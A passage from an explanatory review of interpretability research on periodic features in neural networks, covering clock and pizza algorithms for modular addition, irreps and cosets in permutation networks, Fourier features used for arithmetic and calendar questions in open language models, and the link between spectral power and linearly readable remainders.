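which is the pizza's score with a squared factor in place of the absolute value. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) covers independent phases. It proves that a layer of ReLU neurons gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer grows, provided that each neuron's output phase is φ + ψ. A neuron's average contribution then depends only on a + b − c, as in the clock's score, even though there is no attention to do any multiplying.

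Two networks can have the same frequencies at the same strength in every weight matrix, even when only one network's output depends on a − b. They differ only in their phases, which a power spectrum leaves out.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked which case occurs in trained transformers. They applied PCA to the inputs of all the neurons that shared a frequency in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two directions held more than 99% of the variance, as expected if the phases are equal. An MLP that received a and b side by side, instead of added together, needed four directions, each with about 25% of the variance. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, neurons in both kinds of transformer mostly responded best when a and b were equal or close together on the circle. The researchers conclude that the pure clock does not occur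 naturally.

This is good evidence about the first MLP layer, but some differences remain. When the researchers recomputed Zhong and colleagues' two measures over all inputs, instead of a random sample of 100, the two kinds of transformer overlapped on both measures, but their typical gradient symmetricity still differed strongly. A few neurons in the networks with standard attention also received a wave in a + b directly, which requires multiplication inside attention. Nanda and colleagues had found such multiplication in two of their network's four heads. My best reading of these results is a mixture of mostly averaging and some clock-like multiplication in attention.

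Researchers haven't settled on one description. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) still calls the clock and the pizza qualitatively different mechanisms. It also shows that training a single neuron on modular addition doesn't always produce a single-frequency wave. Both unifying accounts assume such waves in the first layer, so they depend on the experimental finding that trained networks usually have them.

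### Frequencies for permutations

Permutations form a group, meaning that one can combine any two of them and undo any one. The numbers under addition modulo 113 also form a group. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, each frequency k gives a representation that assigns to the number n a rotation of the plane by the angle w_k·n. Irreducible representations, or irreps, are those that don't split into smaller ones. Irreps generalize frequencies, because any function on a group is a sum of parts, one for each irrep, just as any list of numbers is a sum of waves.

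The six permutations of three objects have three irreps. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation, like frequency 0. The sign irrep assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The third irrep assigns a 2 × 2 matrix to each permutation. If the objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation rotates the triangle, reflects it or leaves it in place, and the matrix describes that movement.

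The transform has to match the operation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) recounts that transformers trained on modular multiplication at first seemed to use every frequency. The ordinary DFT takes the numbers in their usual order, which suits addition. For multiplication modulo 7, the nonzero numbers can instead be listed as powers of 3, in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their exponents, or discrete logarithms, which a clock algorithm can do. The algorithm's waves have a few clear frequencies in this order, but their power spreads over many frequencies in the usual order.

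### Matrix products or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations of five objects. The 120 such permutations form a group with seven irreps. In the main network, the sign irrep and the four-dimensional standard irrep accounted for almost all the variance of the embeddings.

The researchers inferred that the network uses a generalised clock algorithm. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab. Traces from the two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that matched the standard matrix of ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.79 expected from guessing.

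In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same set-up and found the same concentration on a few irreps. But they found no matrix multiplication, apart from multiplying the 1s and −1s of the sign irrep. They noticed that, across the permutations, the input to most neurons took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as all the permutations that leave object 1 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. For example, one coset of the subgroup that fixes object 1 contains all the permutations that move object 1 to place 3. Residue classes are cosets too. Modulo 12, the multiples of 3 form a subgroup whose cosets are the residue classes mod 3.

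Suppose a neuron tests whether applying b and then a moves object 5 to place 1. Permutation b moves object 5 to some place, and a moves the object at some place to place 1. The test succeeds if these two places are the same. In Stander and colleagues' example, the neuron represents the five places as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for a, and with the signs reversed for b. The two values add to zero exactly when the places match. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so other neurons with opposite signs have to detect them. Tests for all 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify any permutation.

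Such a network never multiplies matrices, yet its neurons concentrate on few irreps. To find how much of an irrep a function contains, one multiplies the irrep's matrix for each permutation by the function's value there and adds up the results. Take three objects and a function that is 1 if object 1 stays in place and 0 otherwise. Only two permutations count, doing nothing and swapping objects 2 and 3. For the sign irrep, the total is 1 − 1 = 0. For the triangle irrep, it is

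(1 0; 0 1) + (1 0; 0 −1) = (2 0; 0 0),

where the semicolons separate the rows. This isn't zero, because the swap leaves one direction unchanged. The function therefore contains the triangle irrep but none of the sign irrep.

Stander and colleagues prove the general rule that a function constant on a subgroup's cosets contains only irreps with a direction that every member of the subgroup leaves unchanged. For example, the function that marks which permutations of five objects fix a given object lies entirely in the standard irrep, apart from its average. The same rule applies to the DFT, where a list of 12 values that depend only on the index mod 3 can have power only at k = 0, 4 and 8.

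The logits are also consistent with both accounts. The trace of a permutation's matrix in the standard representation is one less than the number of objects the permutation leaves in place. The trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is therefore the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets gets the same number.

Stander and colleagues looked for predictions on which the coset and matrix multiplication accounts differ. If the neurons test whether a total is zero, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because negative totals would then count too. Across 128 networks, this replacement cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that matrix multiplication would not predict this. However, they could not explain why the trained neurons concentrated on one irrep when many subgroups have functions that spread over several,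 so the coset account is also incomplete.

### Checking an explanation with a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. In the standard irrep for five objects, each permutation rearranges five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. (With four objects, the points would be the corners of a tetrahedron.) In the trained networks, a neuron's input weight for a permutation is the position along a fixed line of one point after the permutation moves it. The point can land in only five places, so the weight is constant on cosets. The weight is also a linear function of the irrep's matrix, so it contains only that irrep.

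Both earlier observations were therefore correct descriptions of the same neurons. To connect them, Wu and colleagues had to measure which combination of matrix entries each neuron used and how the neurons worked together. The total strength of an irrep omits this information, just as a power spectrum omits phase.

They tested the explanation by turning it into a compact proof, a guarantee of the network's minimum accuracy that takes less computation than trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations. A program builds the idealised network that the explanation describes and calculates the margin between the correct answer's logit and the others. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised network's. If the bound is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be correct.

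Computing the guaranteed accuracy took 0.75 seconds on average across 100 trained networks, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair of inputs. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. In many of the 0% cases, Wu and colleagues found that the weights did not fit their explanation. A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for every network, although they caution that a poor guarantee may come from an overly conservative proof.

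They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot be correct, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those tests therefore supports the coset account only weakly, though failing them would have been strong evidence against it.

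## Do language models compute with the periodic features found inside them?

The small networks that learned modular addition or permutations were each trained on one task, whereas a language model learns from general text. Ordinary addition also doesn't wrap around, so waves are a less obvious way to do it. Even so, the vectors for numbers in many language models have spectral peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether deleting, replacing or shifting these waves changes the models' answers, and in several open models it does. How the models use the waves is less clear, and an early guess about how they answer calendar questions was wrong for at least one model.

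### Filtering the waves out of GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. After this training, it answered 99.74% of new questions correctly.

They multiplied the output of each attention and MLP layer by the model's final matrix to get that layer's contribution to the score of every number from 0 to 520. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near the right answer, 108, while others raised the scores of all numbers with a particular remainder. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the scores of even numbers. A DFT of these scores across the possible answers showed peaks near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 (2.5 is a harmonic of 5), and the MLPs also had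 strong long-period components.

Slow and fast waves complement each other. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is high for numbers of about the right size, but its value at 109 is still 0.9999 of the maximum. A wave of period 2 that peaks at 108 is at its lowest at 109, but it peaks again at 208. In this example, adding the five strongest waves was enough to put the maximum at 108.

The researchers then filtered the layers' outputs, replacing each with the nearest vector whose scores contained no waves in a chosen band. The band's boundary was at a period of about 10.4. The table shows the accuracy after filtering.

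| Layers filtered | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its remainders. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. But the MLPs must also help compute remainders, because removing fast waves from both kinds of layer did far more damage than removing them from attention alone. Each filter also removed a whole band, so the experiment doesn't show that the model used the peaks themselves rather than the weaker waves around them.

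The periodic features came from pretraining on text. When the researchers trained the same architecture on addition from random starting weights, it developed no such spectral peaks. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 53.95%, but with number embeddings copied from the pretrained model and held fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. The copied embeddings contain more than periodic features, so this result shows that pretrained number embeddings help, but not which part of them is responsible.

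Zhou and colleagues also found the peaks in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they had not trained on addition, but they did not try removing the peaks from these models. Finding a peak is much weaker evidence that a model computes with it, as the unreadable peak in Fu and colleagues' LSTM showed.

### Replacing a number with a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, intervened in three models without any extra training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, all with 6 to 8 billion weights. The task was to add two numbers below 100. They proposed that the vector for a number a is approximately C·B(a), where C is a fitted matrix and B(a) is a list of nine values: a itself, plus

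cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With one period, this describes a helix, which goes round a circle while climbing steadily. The version with four periods climbs while going round four circles at different speeds.

A peak in a spectrum can depend on how many points are analysed. GPT-J's vectors for 360 numbers had a clear peak at period 2, but the peak was missing when 361 numbers were used. With an odd number of points, no DFT frequency has a period of exactly 2, so leakage shrinks the peak. The period-2 wave was still in the vectors, and later tests showed that it affected the model's answers.

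The main test was activation patching, which copies an activation into a run of the model on a different input. The researchers gave GPT-J a question with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix formula's vector for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer for three tasks.

| Replacement | a + b | a × 1.5 | a divided by 5, rounded down |
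|---|---|---|---|
| The real vector | 8.34 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| Leading principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Deleting the helix directions harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole vector. The principal components did better than the helix in the other two tasks, so the vectors must contain something useful for those tasks that the helix leaves out.

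Kantamneni and Tegmark also argued that the models add using the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads copies the waves for a and b to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce waves in a + b, and later layers turn these into an answer. They modelled the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with sums of waves, and these formulas gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real inputs. But they could not isolate the step that turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b. The pizza algorithm also ends with waves in a + b, so finding such waves doesn't show which algorithm produced them. In Llama 3.1-8B, the waves in a + b had less influence on the answer, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that the models use the waves, but much weaker evidence that they use the clock algorithm.

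They also suggest why a model might use waves rather than a simple number line. GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 lie close to a straight line (R² = 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit), but adding positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. A small error on the line is enough to land on a neighbouring number, whereas neighbouring numbers on a circle of period 10 are 36° apart.

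### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had misread one digit.

In base 10, probes trained to place each digit of a number at an angle on its own circle recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, they rarely exceeded 20%. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so its tokenizer doesn't force it to represent digits separately.

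These circles closely resemble the waves in the helix. For 375, the circle for the tens digit has an angle of 7/10 of a turn, or 252°, and a wave of period 100 puts it at 75/100 of a turn, or 270°. The two angles never differ by more than about 32° for any number, so the two studies may well have found the same structure and described it differently.

To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the number to the opposite point on one digit's circle. This should add 5 to that digit, dropping any carry, so editing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the units and hundreds digits and 10% of the time for the tens. About half of the answers were close to it. A comparable edit along a straight number line produced the intended number less than 1% of the time, and random replacement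 would do so 0.1% of the time.

The circles clearly influence the answer, but most edits did not produce the exact answer intended. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold the number in a second form, or that some of the information had already moved elsewhere in the model before layer 3, where they intervened.

### Weekdays and months

Weekdays and months repeat in cycles, so a clock algorithm seems a natural way to answer calendar questions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the seven weekdays and twelve months arranged in order on circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and then grouped similar directions.

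A model can represent weekdays or months in a circle and still fail to answer calendar questions. GPT-2 has such circles, but on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" it got 8 of 49 right, about what guessing would give. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The circles can arise from patterns in the training text, whether or not the model later uses them.

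In these two models, Engels and colleagues moved the vector at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced its components outside the circle's plane with their averages over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire vector, so the models read the day or month from the circle.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1-8B solves such problems by ordinary addition rather than by turning the circle. When asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February.

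They showed this by moving the sum between prompts. To find a small set of directions that hold the sum, they looked for ones where swapping activity between two prompts changes the answer as predicted. Then they copied the activity along these directions from month questions into plain addition prompts. In over 60% of cases the model answered with the predicted number, such as 14, or with that number plus 100. It never answered with a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but activity copied from them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet wrapped the sum around the year.

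The sum appears at the last position of the prompt in layer 18, but a circle for the answer's month or day becomes reliably detectable there only in layers 22 to 25. The waves in layer 18 have periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, with no special role for 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these waves on plain addition, then used the probes to shift the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal to do this, which suggests that other information still supported the original answer.

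The two studies are compatible because the calendar circle supplies the input and reappears with the output, while the addition uses other waves. Engels and colleagues' intervention changed the inputs to the addition, so it could not show how the model combined them. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1-8B, and Mistral 7B may work differently.

Another question is whether positions between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found a similar but small shift in Llama 3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did.

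Moving a day's vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vectors mostly stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre, instead of landing between the two days on the circle.

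Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. Their other evidence is that moving steadily around the circle in an early layer barely changes the output near each day but changes it quickly between days. Part of this pattern comes from the scores of the weekday words, though a weaker version remains without them. Weekdays are a discrete concept, so the result may not carry over to a continuous one such as colour.

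### Waves or rules of thumb?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives an account of arithmetic in language models that does not rely on periodic features. The researchers studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on all four basic operations. In Llama 3 8B, the components they identified as the arithmetic circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

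Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. They counted a match when the prompts that most activated a neuron overlapped sufficiently with those the rule predicted. They consider periodic features only one part of a more complex mechanism for arithmetic.

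GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both this study and Kantamneni and Tegmark's. The two studies conflict much less than they appear to, because a neuron can follow a simple rule and also be periodic. For example, a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 3 has periodic activation, with period 10.

In layer 18 of Llama 3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues identified 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, that write to the directions holding the sum. Each neuron's activation repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output goes to the wave of the same period. Of the two neurons with period 2, one is active when an even number is added to an odd one, and the other when both numbers are even. Switching off these two shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas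 switching off all the remaining neurons in that MLP left it at 86%.

The accounts differ on how the neurons work together. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron adds its own vote for certain answers. If neurons jointly build a wave, each neuron's output is an arrow in the plane of that wave, and the arrows must add up to one that points to the right remainder. Feucht and colleagues show this more organised arrangement for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, with the neurons' combined arrow pointing to the right place for 18 + 4.

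A neuron that is active only for results from 150 to 180 isn't periodic, and that range describes its activity much more simply than a sum of many waves would. The evidence fits a mechanism in which some neurons build waves and others pick out ranges.

### A newer model with a different result

Most of the evidence for periodic features in arithmetic comes from a few open models released between 2019 and 2024. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared one of them, Llama 3.1-8B, with a newer Google model, Gemma 4-12B. It found that changing the periodic features in Llama to encode a different number made that number the model's top answer in 52% of cases. In Gemma, the same kind of edit worked about 5% of the time, close to chance, at every layer and position tested.

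The paper also uses Feucht and colleagues' search method to identify the directions that control each model's answer. Although the geometry looks similar in both models, the directions closest to the waves account for most of the control in Llama, while in Gemma most of it depends on directions outside the visible periodic pattern.

One possible reason is how a model's tokenizer splits numbers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and that probes found the digits arranged on a circle in deeper layers. A model that receives digits separately has to combine them, so a periodic feature of the whole number may be the wrong thing to change. This is a guess, because the two models also differ in other ways. Whatever the reason, a result from Llama may not hold for language models in general.

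### Counting characters on a rippled curve

Wavy structure can also help a model with a quantity that doesn't repeat. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without direct information about their length. To predict a line break, it has to count the characters so far, work out the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

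The researchers averaged the model's activations in layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. These 150 vectors lie along a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. Deleting these six directions greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the activations along these directions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line, so the curve is part of the computation.

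The model stores the count along a curve that bends through six dimensions. A linear probe would have given a misleading picture of this shape, because it predicts the count well (R² = 0.985), which might suggest a straight line. On a line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over vectors of very different lengths. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve this but would require 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that uses far fewer dimensions while keeping neighbouring counts distinguishable and all the vectors at similar lengths.

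The ripples are a consequence of squeezing the curve into so few dimensions. Ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all others. Suppose instead that the counts lie on a closed loop and the model can use only five dimensions: a constant, plus a cosine and a sine at each of the two lowest frequencies. With equal weights, the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is

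(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5.

Similarity is 1 at 0°, falls to 0 at 72° and about −0.25 at 104°, then rises to 0.2 at 180°, even though nothing about the count repeats. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Claude's vectors and in a simulation where points on a sphere attract their near neighbours and repel the rest.

The model uses the bends in the curve to compare the count with the line width. Certain attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. A single number line would not allow these offsets, because it can't be rotated. The ripples also create false matches between counts and widths that are far apart, but these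 are weaker than the true matches, and attention mostly suppresses them.

Knowing which heads were involved also led the researchers to a way to disrupt the count. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the top prediction.

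## Does a spectral peak mean the model holds usable information?

Fu and colleagues found the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. They also found the same peaks without using a model, by counting how often each number appears in a body of text and taking the DFT of the counts.

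The reason is that people like round numbers. In many languages, multiples of ten are more common than the numbers next to them, and multiples of five are too, to a lesser degree. The preference for multiples of ten would be enough to produce peaks at periods 5 and 2 as well, because these are harmonics of period 10.

A model can easily learn these counts because it must learn to predict common tokens more often than rare ones. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds that a single direction in the output matrix encodes the logarithm of each token's frequency, early in training and across model families. The networks that Fu and colleagues trained use the same matrix for output and embedding. An embedding that encoded only a number's frequency would have the peaks, but it would help little in distinguishing numbers that end in 3 from numbers that end in 7.

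### What the power at a period measures

Fu and colleagues prove how spectral power relates to readable remainders. Take the embeddings e(n) of the numbers 0 to N − 1 and sort them into residue classes mod T, where T divides N. Let μ_r be the mean embedding of class r, and μ the mean of all the embeddings. The between-class variance measures how far apart the class means lie, and the within-class variance measures how widely the members of a class scatter around their own mean:

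Tr(S_B) = (1/T) Σ |μ_r − μ|², summed over the T classes

Tr(S_W) = (1/N) Σ |e(n) − μ_r|², summed over all n, where r is the class of n.

S_B and S_W are the covariance matrices for the two kinds of variation, and the trace Tr adds up the variances of all coordinates.

Fu and colleagues scale the DFT by 1/√N, which makes every power N times smaller than in the formula given earlier. On that scale, let Φ_T be the total power at periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on up to T/(T − 1). The theorem rests on the identity

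Tr(S_B) = Φ_T/N.

Each of these waves repeats every T steps, so it has the same value at every member of a residue class. Multiplying the embeddings by the wave and summing therefore gives a result that depends only on the class means. The harmonics are in effect a short DFT of the T class means, and a DFT preserves total squared size up to a constant factor. In the same way, power at the other frequencies above zero adds up to the within-class variance.

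If Φ_T is zero, all the class means are equal. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from embeddings, proves that the class means are equal if and only if no linear predictor beats a constant guess on any convex loss, such as the logistic loss commonly used to train probes.

Fu and colleagues make the stronger claim that no linear probe can then classify n mod T above chance. This can be false because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The even numbers and the odd numbers both average zero, so there is no power at period 2, but the rule "odd if positive" is right for four of the six. A probe fitted with logistic loss would not find this rule because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, its best fit to such data is a constant score. So the theorem holds for linear probes trained in the usual way, but it doesn't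 cover nonlinear probes.

### The same power, readable or not

Large power guarantees much less. For their counterexample, Fu and colleagues write each number as n = r + T·m, so that with T = 10, r is the last digit and m is the number formed by the digits before it. The embedding is a single value:

e(n) = A·r + B·m.

When N = 100 and A = 1, the mean of class r is r + 4.5B and the overall mean is 4.5 + 4.5B. Their difference, r − 4.5, doesn't depend on B. Its average square is 8.25, so the harmonic power is 100 × 8.25 = 825 for every B. The within-class variance is 8.25·B², which grows without limit as B increases.

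| B | Harmonic power | Within-class variance | Power at period 10 | Power at the two neighbouring frequencies | Best accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 825 | 0.02 | 262 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 100% |
| 5 | 825 | 206 | 262 | 80 and 54 | 19% |
| 10 | 825 | 825 | 262 | 321 and 218 | 19% |

When B is 0.05, e(n) lies between 3 and 3.45 for numbers ending in 3 and starts at 4 for those ending in 4, so nine cut-offs separate all the classes. When B is 10, e(n) equals n, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 ten times along the line. A linear classifier can give each digit only one unbroken stretch of that line. It does best by classifying 0 to 8 correctly and answering 9 for everything else, which gives 19 correct answers out of 100. For 1,000 numbers, the highest possible accuracy is 10.9%.

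The ordinary number line has no peak at period 10, because its power falls smoothly from slow waves to fast ones. Large harmonic power therefore doesn't always mean there is a peak. The row for B = 5 does have a peak, with power at period 10 more than three times that of either neighbour, but the best accuracy is still 19%.

The counterexample works only if the two terms share a coordinate. If they have separate coordinates, as in (r, 5m), the power spectrum stays the same at every frequency above zero, but a probe can ignore the second coordinate and get the last digit right every time. A power spectrum adds up the power of all coordinates, so it can't distinguish the embedding with 19% accuracy from the one with 100%. Fu and colleagues put the two terms on one line in their proof, but their web summary describes independent axes, which would undo the counterexample.

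For embeddings with many coordinates, Fu and colleagues bound how well the best single direction separates the classes. They measure this by the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction, λ, and prove that

Φ_T / (N·(T − 1)·w_max) ≤ λ ≤ Φ_T / (N·w_min),

where w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest within-class variances along any direction. If the scatter is much wider in some directions than in others, the two bounds are far apart and the power says little about λ. Their LSTM, for example, had more power at period 10 than their transformer, but its λ was about a hundred times smaller.

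Such a case can arise with raw number frequencies. The preference for round numbers creates the peaks, but frequency also depends on size. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 1.7 million numbers from the British National Corpus in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, and found that size is one of four main influences on how common a number is. Small numbers are more common than large ones, so each residue class is spread over a wide range of frequencies, much as a large B spreads it along the line.

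### Which networks learn readable remainders?

To find out what makes the difference, Fu and colleagues trained networks of roughly 300 million weights from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They tried a transformer, an LSTM and two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. They also tried two optimizers (rules for updating the weights), AdamW and Muon. For comparison, they built word vectors from the same text with word2vec, which learns by predicting words from their neighbours, and with PPMI, a table of how much more often words occur together than they would by chance.

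The probe scores are Cohen's kappa, κ = (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T), which is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect classification at any T. A κ of 85.4% at T = 10 corresponds to 86.9% accuracy.

| System | κ for n mod 10, Muon | κ for n mod 10, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not trained | near 0% |
| word2vec (no such choice) | 29.3% | 29.3% |
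| PPMI (no such choice) | 27.1% | 27.1% |

All of them had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The LSTM failed to learn readable remainders with either 4 or 12 layers, so depth was not the problem. Adding residual connections like those in a transformer helped it learn them. Recurrence evidently doesn't prevent this, since Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent too.

How well a probe can read information also depends on what it is trained to predict. For the transformer trained with Muon, κ was 85.4% for mod 10 but only 63.5% for mod 5. The last digit determines the remainder mod 5, so reducing the mod-10 probe's answers mod 5 would give a κ of at least 84%. The direct mod-5 probe probably did worse because it must put numbers ending in 2 and 7, for example, into a single region with flat boundaries, even if their representations lie far apart.

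Readout of remainders mod 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance in these networks. Larger pretrained models do better. In GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3, κ for mod 10 is at least 99.9%. Llama 3 8B also reaches 99.8% for mod 3 but is at chance for mod 7, while DeepSeek-V3 reaches 84.4% even for mod 7. So some small networks and word vectors have a spectral peak even though the remainder is hard to read out, while at period 10 in these three language models the remainder is almost perfectly readable.

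### Changing the text

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer fixed and reduced the information it could learn from. In the harshest version, they replaced each number with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. This kept each number as common as before but removed all connection with the surrounding words and numbers. In a milder version, they swapped runs of numbers between documents, so the numbers kept their natural order but appeared among the wrong words. Other versions left the text unchanged and limited the network's context to either a few tokens or a block containing only a few numbers.

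| Change | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers per block | 77.2% |
| At most 2 numbers per block | 53.0% |
| One number per block | 45.0% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8% |
| Numbers drawn at random | chance |

The peaks survived every change, even in the random version, where the network had nothing to learn about numbers except their frequencies. This is the best evidence that number frequencies alone are enough to produce the peaks. Readable remainders require more than frequencies. With one number per block, the network can learn only from the words around a number, which gets it about halfway to readable remainders. Letting numbers interact makes up most of the difference. This agrees with theories that derive the geometry of embeddings from which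 words occur together, though the experiment doesn't identify which phrases matter.

### Periods from arithmetic

A network that never sees ordinary text can also acquire readable remainders. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition, splitting long numbers into tokens of three digits. For numbers of up to nine digits, each token of the answer is

c_i = (a_i + b_i + carry) mod 1000,

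so every position is a small problem in modular addition. Since the output matrix is also the embedding matrix, training pushes the embeddings towards waves whose periods divide 1,000. With both optimizers, the networks developed sharp peaks and near-perfect κ for mod 2, 5 and 10.

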